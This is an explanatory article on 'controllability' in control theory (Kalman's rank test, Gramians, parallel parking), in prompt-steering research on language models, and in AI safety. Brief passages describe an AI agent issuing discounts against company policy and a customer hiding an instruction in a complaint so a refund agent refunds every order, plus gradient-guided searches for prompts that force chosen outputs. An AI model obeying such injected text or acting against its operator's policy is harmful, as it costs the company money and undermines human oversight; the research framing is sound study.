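# What "controllability" means in control theory, language-model steering and AI safety

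## One word, three questions about a system

"Controllability" has at least three technical meanings, all concerning outside influence on a system. In control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with steering machines and other changing systems, a system is controllable if the available inputs can move it from any condition to any other. In research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, a model is controllable if a person can get it to produce a chosen output. In AI safety, an AI system is controllable if people can stop or redirect it while it is running.

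These are different properties, and a system can have one without the others. The shared word makes this easy to miss, partly because "control" was a loose term long before AI researchers adopted it. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in their textbook *Feedback Systems* that its meaning often varies between communities, and for their own purposes define it as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects other uses, including a military commander's authority over part of what other units do and the process by which a firm's managers make sure that their staff carry out a strategy. Many of these uses go back to cybernetics, the study of communication and feedback that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

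### The vocabulary of control, with a thermostat

A house with a furnace and a thermostat is enough to introduce the main terms.

The *state* of a system is the information about it at one moment that, together with future inputs, determines what it will do next. If the system is random, the state determines the probabilities. Åström and Murray give the example of the solar system, where an astronomer can predict the planets' motion from their current positions and velocities without knowing how they got there. What counts as the state depends partly on how detailed a model the engineer wants. For a house, the air temperature might be enough, but a more careful model would add the temperature of the walls, because warm walls keep heating a room after the furnace shuts off.

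An *input* is anything a controller can set from outside the system, here the furnace. The weather also affects the house, but nobody sets it, so engineers treat it as a disturbance. An *output* is what someone can measure or read from the system. In *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter that also uses a house and a furnace, the output is the room temperature. The output often contains much less information than the state. For example, a thermometer in the hall doesn't measure the temperature of the walls.

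The *controller* is the person, device or program that chooses the inputs. In a heating system, it is the thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with the value on the dial and turns the heat on or off. *Feedback* means choosing inputs based on what the system has just done. A timer that runs the furnace from six to eight every morning uses no feedback, so it runs the furnace just as long on a warm day. Åström and Murray point out that real thermostats need to be a bit more complex than usually described, because heat arrives with a delay. A good one turns the furnace off slightly before the room reaches the target temperature.

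That leaves the *reachable set*: all the states or outputs that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose it is 5°C outside, the house loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside every hour, and the furnace adds 3 degrees an hour at full power. If T is the temperature now and u is the fraction of full power, anywhere from 0 to 1, then the temperature an hour later is

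T′ = T − 0.1(T − 5) + 3u

From 15°C, an hour with the furnace off gives 14°C and an hour at full power gives 17°C, so the reachable set after one hour is every temperature from 14°C to 17°C. After two hours it is 13.1°C to 18.8°C. No matter how much time passes, the house never quite reaches 35°C, where the losses would cancel the heating, or cools to 5°C. The reachable set depends on the starting point, the time allowed and the inputs permitted. It does not depend on the thermostat, because 17°C is in the set as long as some furnace setting leads there, even though a badly made thermostat might never select that setting.

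If the same furnace heats two identical rooms that start at the same temperature, each room can reach 17°C. But no setting can bring one room to 17°C and the other to 14°C, because the furnace heats both equally. Åström and Murray make the same point with two identical pendulums on a single cart, where any push on the cart moves both alike. Someone who looks only at the thermometer in one room would miss the problem, because that output can be brought to any desired value within limits, even though the state as a whole cannot.

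### What a language model and an AI agent are

A *language model* is a program that continues text. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a function that takes the list of tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the list and repeats. A *prompt* is text that a person or another program supplies to the model. The paper treats the prompt as an input in the control theorist's sense, and the whole list of tokens so far as the state. This system is unusual by an engineer's standards because its state keeps getting longer, whereas the number of temperatures that describe a house stays the same.

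The model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of simple processing units, with connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. The weights normally stay fixed after that. The numbers that the units compute while the model works on a text are its *activations*, which differ from text to text. Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs, which is called *activation steering*. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) counts both this and a prompt as inputs.

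An *AI agent* is a system, usually with a language model at its core, that can act as well as write. Software connects the model to tools such as a database, a mail account or a payment system. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the important difference from earlier generative AI is that agents directly affect their environment and the systems they connect to.

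### Three questions about a refund agent

Suppose an online shoe company lets an AI agent answer customers' emails. The developer who set up the agent gave it standing instructions. For each email, the agent looks up the order, decides what to do and writes a reply. It can also issue refunds through the company's payment system. A customer service manager monitors it. One morning a customer writes that the sole of an €80 pair of boots has split. Is this agent controllable?

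A control theorist would ask whether the agent's inputs can bring its internal state anywhere. If the inputs are the mails and standing instructions, and the state is the model's activations, the answer is almost certainly no. There are only finitely many texts of any given length, so nearly all conceivable activation patterns correspond to no text. Cheng and colleagues call a related limit the discrete bottleneck. Because prompts consist of separate symbols, they can reach only a countable set of outputs, even when the output is a score on a continuous scale. Bhargava and colleagues instead take the text so far as the state. The inputs still can't bring the agent to every state, because tokens are only ever added and no input can return it to its state before it read the complaint.

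Someone who works on prompting would ask only whether some prompt makes the agent write a given reply. For "We are sorry about your boots, and your refund is on its way", one very probably exists, because the developer can put the sentence into the standing instructions and tell the agent to use it. The answer might be different for a reply that insults the customer, if the model's makers have trained it to refuse. It might also be different if only the customer writes prompts. Even when the agent writes exactly the given reply, the refund it promises may never be sent.

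The manager has a more urgent problem if the agent has sent the €80 to the wrong account and is about to send it again. Can the manager halt it partway through the task? That depends on whether the software between the agent and the payment system checks for a stop command before each payment, and on whether the manager notices in time. It has little to do with activations or prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Casper and colleagues list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, and the shop could easily have one without the other, for example if the stop button works but the manager is at lunch.

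Other combinations of answers are possible. If the company lets the agent work through the night's mail as one batch that nobody can interrupt, the developer can still script every reply, but the manager can't stop the agent. If the agent has a good stop switch but its model ignores half its instructions, the manager can stop it but the developer can't reliably script its replies. The manager may be unable to stop even a system that is controllable in the control theorist's sense. For example, a furnace may be able to bring a house's rooms to any temperature in its range, but the tenant can't turn it off if the thermostat is in the landlord's locked cupboard.

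Halting is in one way a much weaker requirement than state controllability, since the agent needs to be able to reach only one state, "stopped". But it has to reach that state on request and quickly, from whatever state it is in. The engineer Rudolf Kalman's definition of state controllability requires only that some input drives the system to the target state in finite time, which could be a year.

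### Five things a claim of controllability has to specify

The claim "the agent is controllable" is incomplete unless it specifies who acts, through which channel, on what quantity, towards which targets and with what guarantee. Some of these distinctions also appear elsewhere. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and they cite a 1996 framework by the psychologist Ellen Skinner that separates the agents, means and ends of control.

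Who acts matters most when people want different things. A customer might hide an instruction in a complaint to make the agent refund every order since January. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Casper and colleagues list defences against it among their research priorities. The company's problem is that an agent that follows the hidden instruction is very controllable by prompt. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent. This definition excludes the human fraudster but includes a supervising program.

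The channel may be an email, the standing instructions, the activations or a switch. The customer has only the email, while the developer may have all four. ISO/IEC use the term "control point" for a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control, which can be a software function or a physical switch. Adding a channel can enlarge the reachable set without changing the model.

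The quantity to be controlled might be the full pattern of activations, the wording of a reply or something computed from the wording. Cheng and colleagues allow any measurement of the model's output, such as the length of a text or the number of cars in a picture. The shop's accountant would care more about the money leaving the account, which can't be measured from the reply's wording.

Target outputs range from every possible output to a single value. Bhargava and colleagues' strict definition of output controllability requires every possible sequence of tokens to be reachable from every starting text. No shop owner needs a system this controllable, and a sensible owner would not want one, since the reachable sequences include every insult and every false promise. Cheng and colleagues require only that every output in a chosen set be reachable from every starting state.

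The guarantee varies a good deal even among people who study the same models. A researcher may show only that some prompt works. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) requires more. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads to it almost surely in a finite number of steps, so a small but non-zero probability is not enough. Bhargava and colleagues also offer a statistical version. It requires that, in a given collection of starting texts and wanted outputs, the share of cases out of reach of prompts of at most k tokens be no more than some small number ε. The manager would want a different guarantee, for example that payments stop within two seconds of pressing the button, whatever the agent is doing.

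In each field the usual answers look roughly like this:

| | State controllability (control theory) | Prompt controllability (language-model research) | Human controllability (AI safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any source of inputs | A user, a developer or an attacker | An authorised person or other outside agent |
| Channel | The inputs in the mathematical model, such as a force or a flow of heat | The prompt | Control points, such as a switch or a stop command |
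| Quantity | The whole state | The text, or a measurement of it such as its length | What the system is doing: running, paused, handed over to a person |
| Targets | Every state, from every starting state | Chosen outputs, from one starting text or from many | A few states, such as "stopped" or "under a person's command" |
| Guarantee | Some input gets there in finite time | Some prompt works, or works with a given probability, or works in a given share of cases | The system accepts and carries out the instruction, preferably within a time limit that someone has tested |

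### The dispute over carrying results across

The three meanings share much of their vocabulary, but researchers dispute how far a result about one applies to another. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) supports applying results broadly. It argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, too often stops at observations of particular models, and that formal control theory should be central to it. The paper divides an AI system into ten layers, from physical hardware up to society and regulation, each with its own states, measurements and means of control. The refund agent would appear in several layers at once, since people can adjust the power supply to its computers, the model's weights, the tone of its replies and the company's refund policy.

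Chin and colleagues are more wary of engineering definitions. They argue that these may suit a nuclear power plant, but that a political party or a schoolteacher can also be in control without access to the physical interventions such definitions require. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a company with a perfect stop button can still lose control. They mention a real case similar to the invented one, in which an Air Canada chatbot issued discounts against company policy. The airline lost some control, although the chatbot didn't gain any.

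The two sides do share some ground. Chin and colleagues take their control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention from control theory and related fields. Perrier concedes that some layers are hard to formalise, but argues that the mathematics can at least help estimate how much control there is in those cases. They disagree mostly about whether the interesting parts of the problem can be written as states and inputs. The furnace needed only one line of algebra, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that deals with thousands of customers, some of whom lie to it.

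## Controllability and observability of dynamical systems

### The problem Kalman was trying to solve

Controllability entered control theory because a proof needed it as an assumption. In the early 1950s, engineers who adjusted a machine's input at regular intervals found that they could sometimes bring an error to exactly zero within a few adjustments, which they called dead-beat control. In 1954 Kalman argued that dead-beat control was possible for any linear system with one input and one output. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), he wrote that this claim was right in the usual cases but that nobody could prove it rigorously at the time.

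In a 1957 paper, Kalman tried to prove that inputs can nearly always affect every part of a system's state, when he should have stated this as an assumption. He called the attempt a "serious conceptual error" in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968). Turning the assumption into a definition solved the problem.

The standard mathematics of the time made the gap hard to see. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, explain that engineers before 1960 mostly described a system from the outside, using a formula called the transfer function that turns an input signal into an output signal. The transfer function is a fraction of two polynomials, and engineers cancelled any factor the polynomials shared. In an example from Kalman's 1960 paper, two identical systems share one input and their outputs are added together. After cancelling, the formula is that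 of a single system, so it leaves out any difference between the states of the two copies. The two identical rooms with one furnace are a case of this. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed such losses for inaccurate stability analyses and for false statements about whether stable control was possible.

In the optimal regulator problem, a common one in engineering, the goal is to find the input that brings a disturbed system back to rest with the smallest total squared error. Kalman used the definition in his 1960 paper to prove that a solution exists, however heavily later errors count, if and only if the system is completely controllable.

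### The rank test

Kalman's theory applies to systems of this form:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The state x is a list of n numbers, and x′ is its rate of change. The inputs are u and the outputs are y. A, B and C are matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list into another by taking weighted sums. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the inputs affect it, and C what the sensors read. Such a system is linear, because doubling both the state and the input doubles the rate of change. (Kalman wrote F, G and H, but almost everyone since has written A, B and C.)

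The system has *state controllability* if, for any two states, some input takes it from one to the other in finite time.

The test for this is easiest to derive when time moves in steps, so that x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Start from zero and apply the inputs u(0), u(1), u(2):

- After one step the state is Bu(0).
- After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1).
- After three steps it is A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2).

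So every state that the system can reach from zero is a weighted sum of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on, and the inputs are the weights. Since the controller can choose the weights freely, the system can reach every state if and only if these columns point in n independent directions. The number of independent directions among a matrix's columns is its rank, so the condition is

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

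The list stops at Aⁿ⁻¹B because later blocks add no new directions. Suppose AᵏB is the first block that adds none, so that each of its columns is a weighted sum of the columns before it. Multiplying by A shows that every column of Aᵏ⁺¹B is a weighted sum of columns of AB, A²B, …, AᵏB, which all lie in directions already on the list. The next block therefore adds nothing, and neither does any later one. Each block before AᵏB adds at least one direction, and there are only n to add, so the additions end by Aⁿ⁻¹B. Kalman's 1960 proof for a single input uses this argument. Stanford University's lecture notes *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) get the same result from the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, by which Aⁿ is always a weighted sum of the lower powers of A. In a system that moves in steps, the inputs can therefore reach within n steps any state they can reach at all.

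The same test works in continuous time. The sum becomes an integral containing the matrix e^(As), which stands for I + As + A²s²/2 + …, where I is the matrix that leaves every list unchanged. The same blocks appear, and the same argument limits how many are needed. This proves that a system that fails the test can't reach every state. The proof that a system that passes can reach every state requires a formula, given below, for an input that takes it there. Kalman's lectures cite a 1963 paper by Kalman, Ho and Narendra for a full treatment.

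Lev Pontryagin's group in Moscow also found the condition, and by 1957 was using a version of it to exclude awkward cases when calculating the fastest way to steer a system. According to the 1968 lectures, Kalman added the interpretation that the condition describes the system itself, regardless of what anyone wants to do with it.

### A cart, a motor and a sensor

Take a cart with a mass of 1 kg on a level track without friction. A motor pushes it forwards or backwards with a force u. The state consists of the position p and the velocity v:

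p′ = v

v′ = u

In matrix form, A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B is the column (0, 1), so AB = (1, 0). B and AB point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. The force changes the velocity directly, which corresponds to B, and changes the position through the velocity, which corresponds to AB. To move the cart one metre from rest to rest, the motor can push with one newton for one second and then brake with one newton for one second.

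The cart can reach some states that it can't stay in. For example, it can pass through position 0 at 5 metres per second, but a moment later its position has changed. It can stay only in states where its velocity is zero.

A system is *observable* if an engineer can work out its starting state from a record of its inputs and sensor outputs. The engineer knows the equations and can subtract the effect of the inputs, so it is enough to consider the system with no input. If the starting state is x, the output at the start is Cx, its first derivative is CAx, its second is CA²x, and so on. Each of these gives equations for x, and together they determine x if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. Higher powers of A don't increase the rank, for the same reason as before but with rows instead of columns.

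If the cart has only a speed sensor, C is the row (0, 1) and CA is (0, 0). The rank is 1, so the cart is unobservable, although the motor can still drive it to any state. The speed readings can be used to work out how far the cart has travelled, but not where it started. With a position sensor, C is (1, 0) and CA is (0, 1). The rank is 2, so the cart is observable, and its velocity can be worked out from how its position changes over time.

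Conversely, if the cart keeps its position sensor but the cable to its motor is cut, it is observable but not controllable.

Stanford University's notes give a less trivial example of lost controllability. A spring and a damper connect two equal masses, and the only input is a force that pulls them together or pushes them apart. The state has four numbers, but the controllability matrix has rank 2. Starting from rest at zero, the masses can only mirror each other's movements, because a force between them can't move their common centre of mass or change their total momentum. But a single sensor that reads one mass's position makes all four numbers observable, since the observability matrix has rank 4.

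The two tests look alike because each is the other one turned on its side. Transposing a matrix, which turns its rows into columns, doesn't change its rank. Transpose the observability matrix and the result is [Cᵀ, AᵀCᵀ, …, (Aᵀ)ⁿ⁻¹Cᵀ], which is the controllability matrix of another system, with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B. Kalman called this relation duality:

(A, B) is controllable if and only if (Aᵀ, Bᵀ) is observable.

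Here Bᵀ takes the place of the sensor matrix. For the cart, the transposed system is x₁′ = 0 and x₂′ = x₁, with a sensor on x₂. This also describes a cart, which coasts at a constant velocity x₁ while the sensor reads its position x₂. So the calculation that proves a motor can steer a cart also proves a position sensor can track one.

Duality connects two different systems, so a controllable system isn't necessarily observable. The cart with the speedometer, for example, is controllable but not observable. Kalman discovered duality while working on how to estimate a signal from noisy measurements. That work produced the Kalman filter, which Bernhard and Deschamps say is now in every GPS receiver. In 1968 Kalman still considered duality a theorem only for linear systems and a useful intuition elsewhere.

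Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) uses the two properties to divide any linear system into four parts: controllable and observable, only controllable, only observable, and neither. If the system starts at rest, only the part that is both controllable and observable affects the relation between input and output. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor, chosen so that their effects balance. The voltage source can change the sum of the two state variables but not their difference, and of these two, only the difference affects the measured current. Starting from rest, the circuit is indistinguishable from a plain resistor, which has no state. Gilbert warned that such hidden parts can be unstable and may then grow until they damage the machine, even though the outputs look normal.

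### What it costs to reach a state

The rank test gives only a yes or a no, and a system can pass it even if its real inputs are too limited to reach some states. The heated house from the previous section can't reach 35°C, but by this test it is controllable to any temperature, because its state is a single number and the furnace affects it. The test allows u to be any number, including ten times full power or a negative setting that would make the furnace cool the house. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) states Kalman's theorem explicitly for inputs without constraints. It also points out that, in continuous time, the condition doesn't depend on the starting state or the time allowed, so a system that is controllable in an hour is also controllable in a millisecond.

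Kalman ended his 1960 paper by asking whether controllability could be a quantity instead of a yes-or-no property. One way to quantify it is to measure how much effort it takes to reach a state. The usual measure is the integral of the squared input over time, which control theorists call energy, although it generally isn't in joules. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) explains that measuring this energy matters in practice because real motors and heaters usually have limited energy.

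The calculation uses a matrix called the controllability Gramian:

W = ∫ e^(As) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀs) ds, from s = 0 to the time allowed, t

When W has an inverse, the least energy that takes the system from zero to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x, and the input u(τ) = Bᵀe^(Aᵀ(t−τ))W⁻¹x achieves it. If W has no inverse, then zᵀWz = 0 for some non-zero z. Since zᵀWz is the integral of |zᵀe^(As)B|², zᵀe^(As)B must be zero at every moment s. Differentiating it repeatedly at s = 0 gives zᵀB = 0, zᵀAB = 0 and so on. Then z is orthogonal to every column of Kalman's matrix, so the rank must be less than n. Full rank therefore guarantees that W has an inverse, and the formula for u gives an input that reaches x, which completes the proof of the rank test.

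Moving the cart one metre from rest to rest in t seconds takes a control energy (the integral of squared force over time) of at least 12/t³. For two seconds the minimum is 1.5 units, slightly less than the 2 units used by pushing and then braking at one newton. The minimum rises to 12 units for one second and 12 billion for a millisecond. The cart is controllable in a millisecond, but only with a motor that can push and brake with at least four million newtons.

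Some directions are expensive no matter how much time there is. Suppose that two rooms share a heater that can also cool, and that the rooms are almost identical. Let x₁ and x₂ be their temperatures relative to the outdoors:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u

x₂′ = −1.01x₂ + u

The second room loses heat 1% faster than the first. Kalman's matrix has the columns (1, 1) and (−1, −1.01), which are barely independent, so the system is controllable. With unlimited time, the four entries of the Gramian are 1/2, 1/2.01, 1/2.01 and 1/2.02. The least energy needed is 4.02 to bring both rooms to +1, and 324,820, about 80,000 times as much, to bring one room to +1 and the other to −1.

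The reason is that the heater cancels out of the difference between the rooms. If d is x₁ − x₂, then d′ = −d + 0.01x₂, so the heater can change d only by making x₂ enormous. If the time unit is an hour, the minimum-energy input heats both rooms to almost 300 degrees above the outdoor temperature about an hour before the end. It then cools them harder and harder until, at the last moment, the heater is removing heat at 808 degrees an hour. One room arrives at +1 and the other at −1, and they immediately start to drift together again. This is not control over the two temperatures in any practical sense.

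Large systems often have this problem. *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control* (2013) describes simulated networks that pass the rank test but whose Gramians are so close to singular that a computer can hardly calculate a working input.

Instability can have the opposite effect, because a small input is enough to send a system in a direction in which it already tends to run away. Stanford University's notes mention that designers of highly manoeuvrable aircraft use this. But stopping a runaway takes force, and the available input may be too small. Kalman's 1960 paper includes a result for inputs of limited size. In the simple system x′ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, setting u = −1 brings the state from 0.9 to zero in about 2.3 time units, but if the state starts at 1.1, it grows forever even with u = −1. The rank test gives the same result for both starting points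 because it doesn't include the limit on u.

### Weaker requirements

Engineers often need to control only a system's output, such as the reading of one thermometer, rather than its whole state. A system has *output controllability* if some input can bring the output y to any value. Since y = Cx, the test is whether [CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] has as many linearly independent columns as there are outputs. Two identical rooms with one heater are not state controllable, but the system is output controllable if the output is the temperature of just one room. A system can also be state controllable but not output controllable, for example when two of its sensors always give the same reading, because no input can make those readings differ.

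*Stabilizability* requires less in a different way. A system is stabilizable if feedback can make the whole state settle to zero, which is possible whenever everything the inputs can't affect dies out by itself. The two identical rooms are stabilizable, because any difference between them fades as they both lose heat. The two carts with a spring between them aren't, because the motor can't stop their centre of mass from drifting. State controllability gives an engineer much more freedom. Kalman states in his lectures that feedback can give a system any desired set of rates of growth and decay if and only if the system is completely controllable. With the single cart, for example, the rule u = −k₁p − k₂v can make an error in position die out as quickly as the engineer likes, given a strong enough motor.

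That rule uses the full state, which the sensors may not provide. Engineers then run an observer, a copy of the system's equations on a computer, and keep correcting it using the difference between predicted and measured outputs. This works only if the system is *detectable*, meaning that everything the sensors can't pick up dies out by itself. Detectability is the dual of stabilizability. A thermometer that reads only the average of the two identical rooms is good enough, since the difference it misses fades. The cart with only a speed sensor isn't detectable, because if the observer's initial estimate of the position is a metre off, it will stay a metre off. When a system is both stabilizable and detectable, engineers can design the feedback rule and the observer separately and then combine them.

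The last of these properties is *controllability to zero*. This is how the 1960 paper actually defines controllability: from every state, some input brings the system to zero. For the continuous-time systems above, it is equivalent to being able to go from any state to any other. In discrete time the two can come apart completely. Consider

x(t+1) = 0

If A and B are both zero, the state becomes zero after one step, whatever it was before and without any input. The system is therefore controllable to zero, but no input can move it to any other state. The controllability matrix used in the rank test has rank zero.

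The 1960 paper avoided the problem by assuming that A has an inverse, so every step can be reversed. By 1968 Kalman had given the two properties separate names, "reachability" for getting from zero to a state and "controllability" for getting from a state to zero, and insisted that they are entirely different concepts. In discrete time, a system that can reach every state can also return from every state to zero, but the converse is guaranteed only if A has an inverse. The same example separates two versions of observability. After one step, the present state is known to be zero, but the outputs from then on cannot reveal what was on the whiteboard before.

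The distinction also matters for random systems. According to *A Unified Kalman-Type Classification of Controllability for Linear Stochastic Systems* (2026), a single rank condition determines both whether inputs can bring such a system exactly to zero and whether they can bring it arbitrarily close to any target. Reaching any target exactly also requires that the inputs can act on the random terms in every direction.

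### Parking a car

The linear theory can give the wrong answer for a system whose response to an input depends on the state it is in. A car is a good example. Its state is its position (x, y) and its heading θ. In a simplified model, the driver sets the speed v and the turning rate ω:

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

θ′ = ω

When the car faces along the x-axis, driving changes only x and turning changes only θ. Neither changes y, so in a linear approximation around this state the rank is 2 instead of 3, and by the rank test parallel parking would be impossible.

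Drivers manage it anyway, by combining moves. Suppose the driver goes forward one metre, turns left by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), reverses one metre and turns back to the right by the same angle. The car now faces the same way as before, but it is 10 centimetres further to the right and half a centimetre further forward. Ten rounds of this shift it sideways by about a metre. (A real car has to roll in order to turn, so it needs more shuffling than this model.)

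The sideways shift occurs because the order of the moves matters. If it didn't, the second half of the sequence would undo the first. The Lie bracket gives the direction of this leftover movement when a system makes two small motions and then reverses each of them in the same order. For driving and turning, the bracket is (sin θ, −cos θ, 0), which is sideways. Driving, turning and sideways movement together span every direction in the state space. For a system that stays where it is when the inputs are zero, as this one does, this guarantees that some sequence of moves leads from any state to any other.

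Kalman's matrix is a special case of the bracket construction. *Linear Systems 2014, Lecture 3* (Glad, 2014) shows that the bracket of a linear system's own motion Ax with a column b of B is −Ab. Taking brackets repeatedly produces B, AB, A²B and so on, apart from the signs. Glad also notes that the linear structure permits much stronger conclusions. In a nonlinear system that moves by itself, the brackets may cover every direction without making every state reachable. For example, the system x₁′ = x₂², x₂′ = u meets the bracket condition, but x₁ cannot decrease because a square is never negative.

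The minimum energy needed to reach a target is also harder to calculate for nonlinear systems. A linear system has one Gramian for a given length of time, and it works for every target. *Minimum-Energy Control For Control-Affine Systems* (2026) explains that no fixed matrix can do the same for nonlinear systems in general, because the answer depends on the path the system takes.

### What the definitions assume

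All of these definitions assume that the controller can choose any permitted input at any moment and that nothing else acts on the system, including another person or program with a different aim. Engineers need different tools, such as supervisory control, when a controller can only forbid some of a system's actions and cannot prevent the others.

The definitions also assume that the equations are known. When Kalman presented the 1960 paper at a congress in Moscow, J. Bray, a British participant, said that for systems with 40 to 100 state variables, the difficulty was designing the experiments to determine the coefficients. A Soviet participant, Rozonoer, objected that a theory with nothing on nonlinear systems was not a general theory. Kalman largely granted both points and replied that basically nothing was known about nonlinear systems at this level of generality.

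A small error in a coefficient can make an uncontrollable system look controllable. The model of the two almost identical rooms is controllable only because their heat-loss rates differ in the second decimal place. If that difference is a 1% error by the engineer, and both rooms really lose heat at the same rate, then the real system isn't controllable. The enormous input that should have left the rooms at +1 and −1 leaves both at +1.

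Kalman's 1963 paper proves that input-output tests of a linear system starting from rest can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable, however many tests an engineer runs. The smallest model that fits such data is therefore always controllable and observable, even if the system itself is not. Kalman later said that controllability had been so confusing in 1957 because the models engineers derived from input-output data were automatically controllable.

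## Controlling what a language model writes

The equations of an open language model are known, because anyone can download its weights. But they are nonlinear and have billions of coefficients, so Kalman's rank test isn't useful here. Researchers instead study the reachable set, mostly by trying inputs and seeing what the model outputs.

### The first definitions

In early 2023, users got a popular chatbot to write replies that readers found spooky or outrageous, and its operator restricted access. *Taming AI Bots*, a paper from May of that year, treats the episode as a control problem and examines whether a user can bring a bot to any state by choosing prompts.

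The simplest definition of reachability isn't useful to an engineer working with a language model, because the reachable set can contain every sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The model picks each token at random, and a setting called the temperature determines how often it departs from the most probable ones. If the temperature is high enough, every sequence has some chance of following any starting text.

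The paper therefore counts a sentence as reachable only if the model produces it with a probability of at least θ. For controllability, θ has to be close to 1. The paper also considers only "meaningful" sentences, those that someone could assemble by cutting up, joining and completing passages from the internet.

Two theorems cover a conversation in which the user and the model take turns adding a token. The user can control the last few tokens only if, whatever the most recent tokens are, some choice of the earlier ones makes the model write any given token next. The sufficient condition is much stronger. Changing one particular earlier token must be enough, and each value of that token must produce a different next token. A real model is unlikely to meet this condition, because you can swap one word in a long email for hundreds of others without changing what the model writes next. *Taming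 AI Bots* postulates something similar for meanings rather than tokens, but acknowledges that nobody could test it exhaustively.

If users can steer a bot into any state, an attacker can steer it into a bad one. But the paper points out that the designer can use the same ability to steer the bot away from bad states, much as a robot plans a path around an obstacle.

### Searching for prompts that work

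Later in 2023, Bhargava and colleagues dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences because they considered it too hard to use in practice. They also removed the randomness by always taking the model's most probable token, and then tested real models.

For a starting text x₀, their *reachable output set* R(x₀) contains every output y that the model writes immediately after x₀ when someone adds a suitable prompt. They exclude the trivial case in which the user simply types y. If the prompt can have at most k tokens, the set is Rᵏ(x₀). The statistical version of controllability from the first section, which they call *k-ε controllability*, then requires that, for a random pair of starting text and wanted output from a given collection,

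Pr[ y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

The starting texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens. The prompt went in front of each passage, and the target output was always a single token. Trying every prompt would have been impossible, because one of the models, Falcon, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts.

The researchers instead searched for prompts that made the target more probable. For prompts of up to three tokens, they tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the one that made the target most probable, and then looked for the best token to put before it. For prompts of four to ten tokens, they started with random tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them, using the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would help. This took about two minutes per target on the smaller models.

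The table gives the share of targets for which a working prompt of at most ten tokens was found. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really comes next in Wikipedia | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considers likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

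So Falcon-7b is k-ε controllable on the first collection with k = 10 and ε = 0.0284.

These percentages are minimums because the search can miss a prompt that works. Some of the 54% of failures in the last row may therefore be targets that a prompt could reach.

Among the targets that the search in the last row reached, the model's initial ranking of a token surprisingly had little to do with how long a prompt was needed to make it the most likely continuation. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough even for tokens that had been among the least likely. A model that almost never writes something may therefore still be able to write it.

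But the experiment covers only one token of output. To produce a whole sentence, the prompt has to make each token of that sentence the most probable one in turn, which Bhargava and colleagues left for future work. Each prompt was also tailored to one starting text and may not work on another.

### A limit for one attention head

Showing that a target is unreachable requires a proof. Bhargava and colleagues give one for a single self-attention head, the component of a language model that passes information between tokens. The proof is easiest to follow if we take one token of the starting text at a time.

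A head represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. To compute its output for a token, it takes a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for every token in the text, with more weight on tokens that it matches more closely. Let y₀ be the output without a prompt. Let g be the total weight on the starting text and s the total weight on the prompt, before the head scales the weights to add up to one. With the prompt, the output is

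y = (g·y₀ + s·v) / (g + s)

where v is the weighted average of the prompt's value vectors.

Now take a target y\*. Some part of y₀ may be at right angles to y\*, and the prompt has to cancel it completely. If that part has length d, then s·v must supply g·d in the opposite direction. But v can't be longer than L, the greatest length that a prompt token's value vector can have, so g·d can be at most s·L. Each of the k prompt tokens adds at most a weight of e^α, so s is at most k·e^α. The target is therefore unreachable if

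d > k·e^α·L / g

Both constants depend on the head's weight matrices and the lengths of the token vectors. If M is the maximum length of a prompt token's vector and M₀ is the maximum for the starting text, then L = σ_v·M and α = σ_q·σ_k·M·M₀/√n. Each σ is the largest factor by which one of the head's three matrices can stretch a vector, and n is the number of entries in the vectors that the head compares to set its attention weights.

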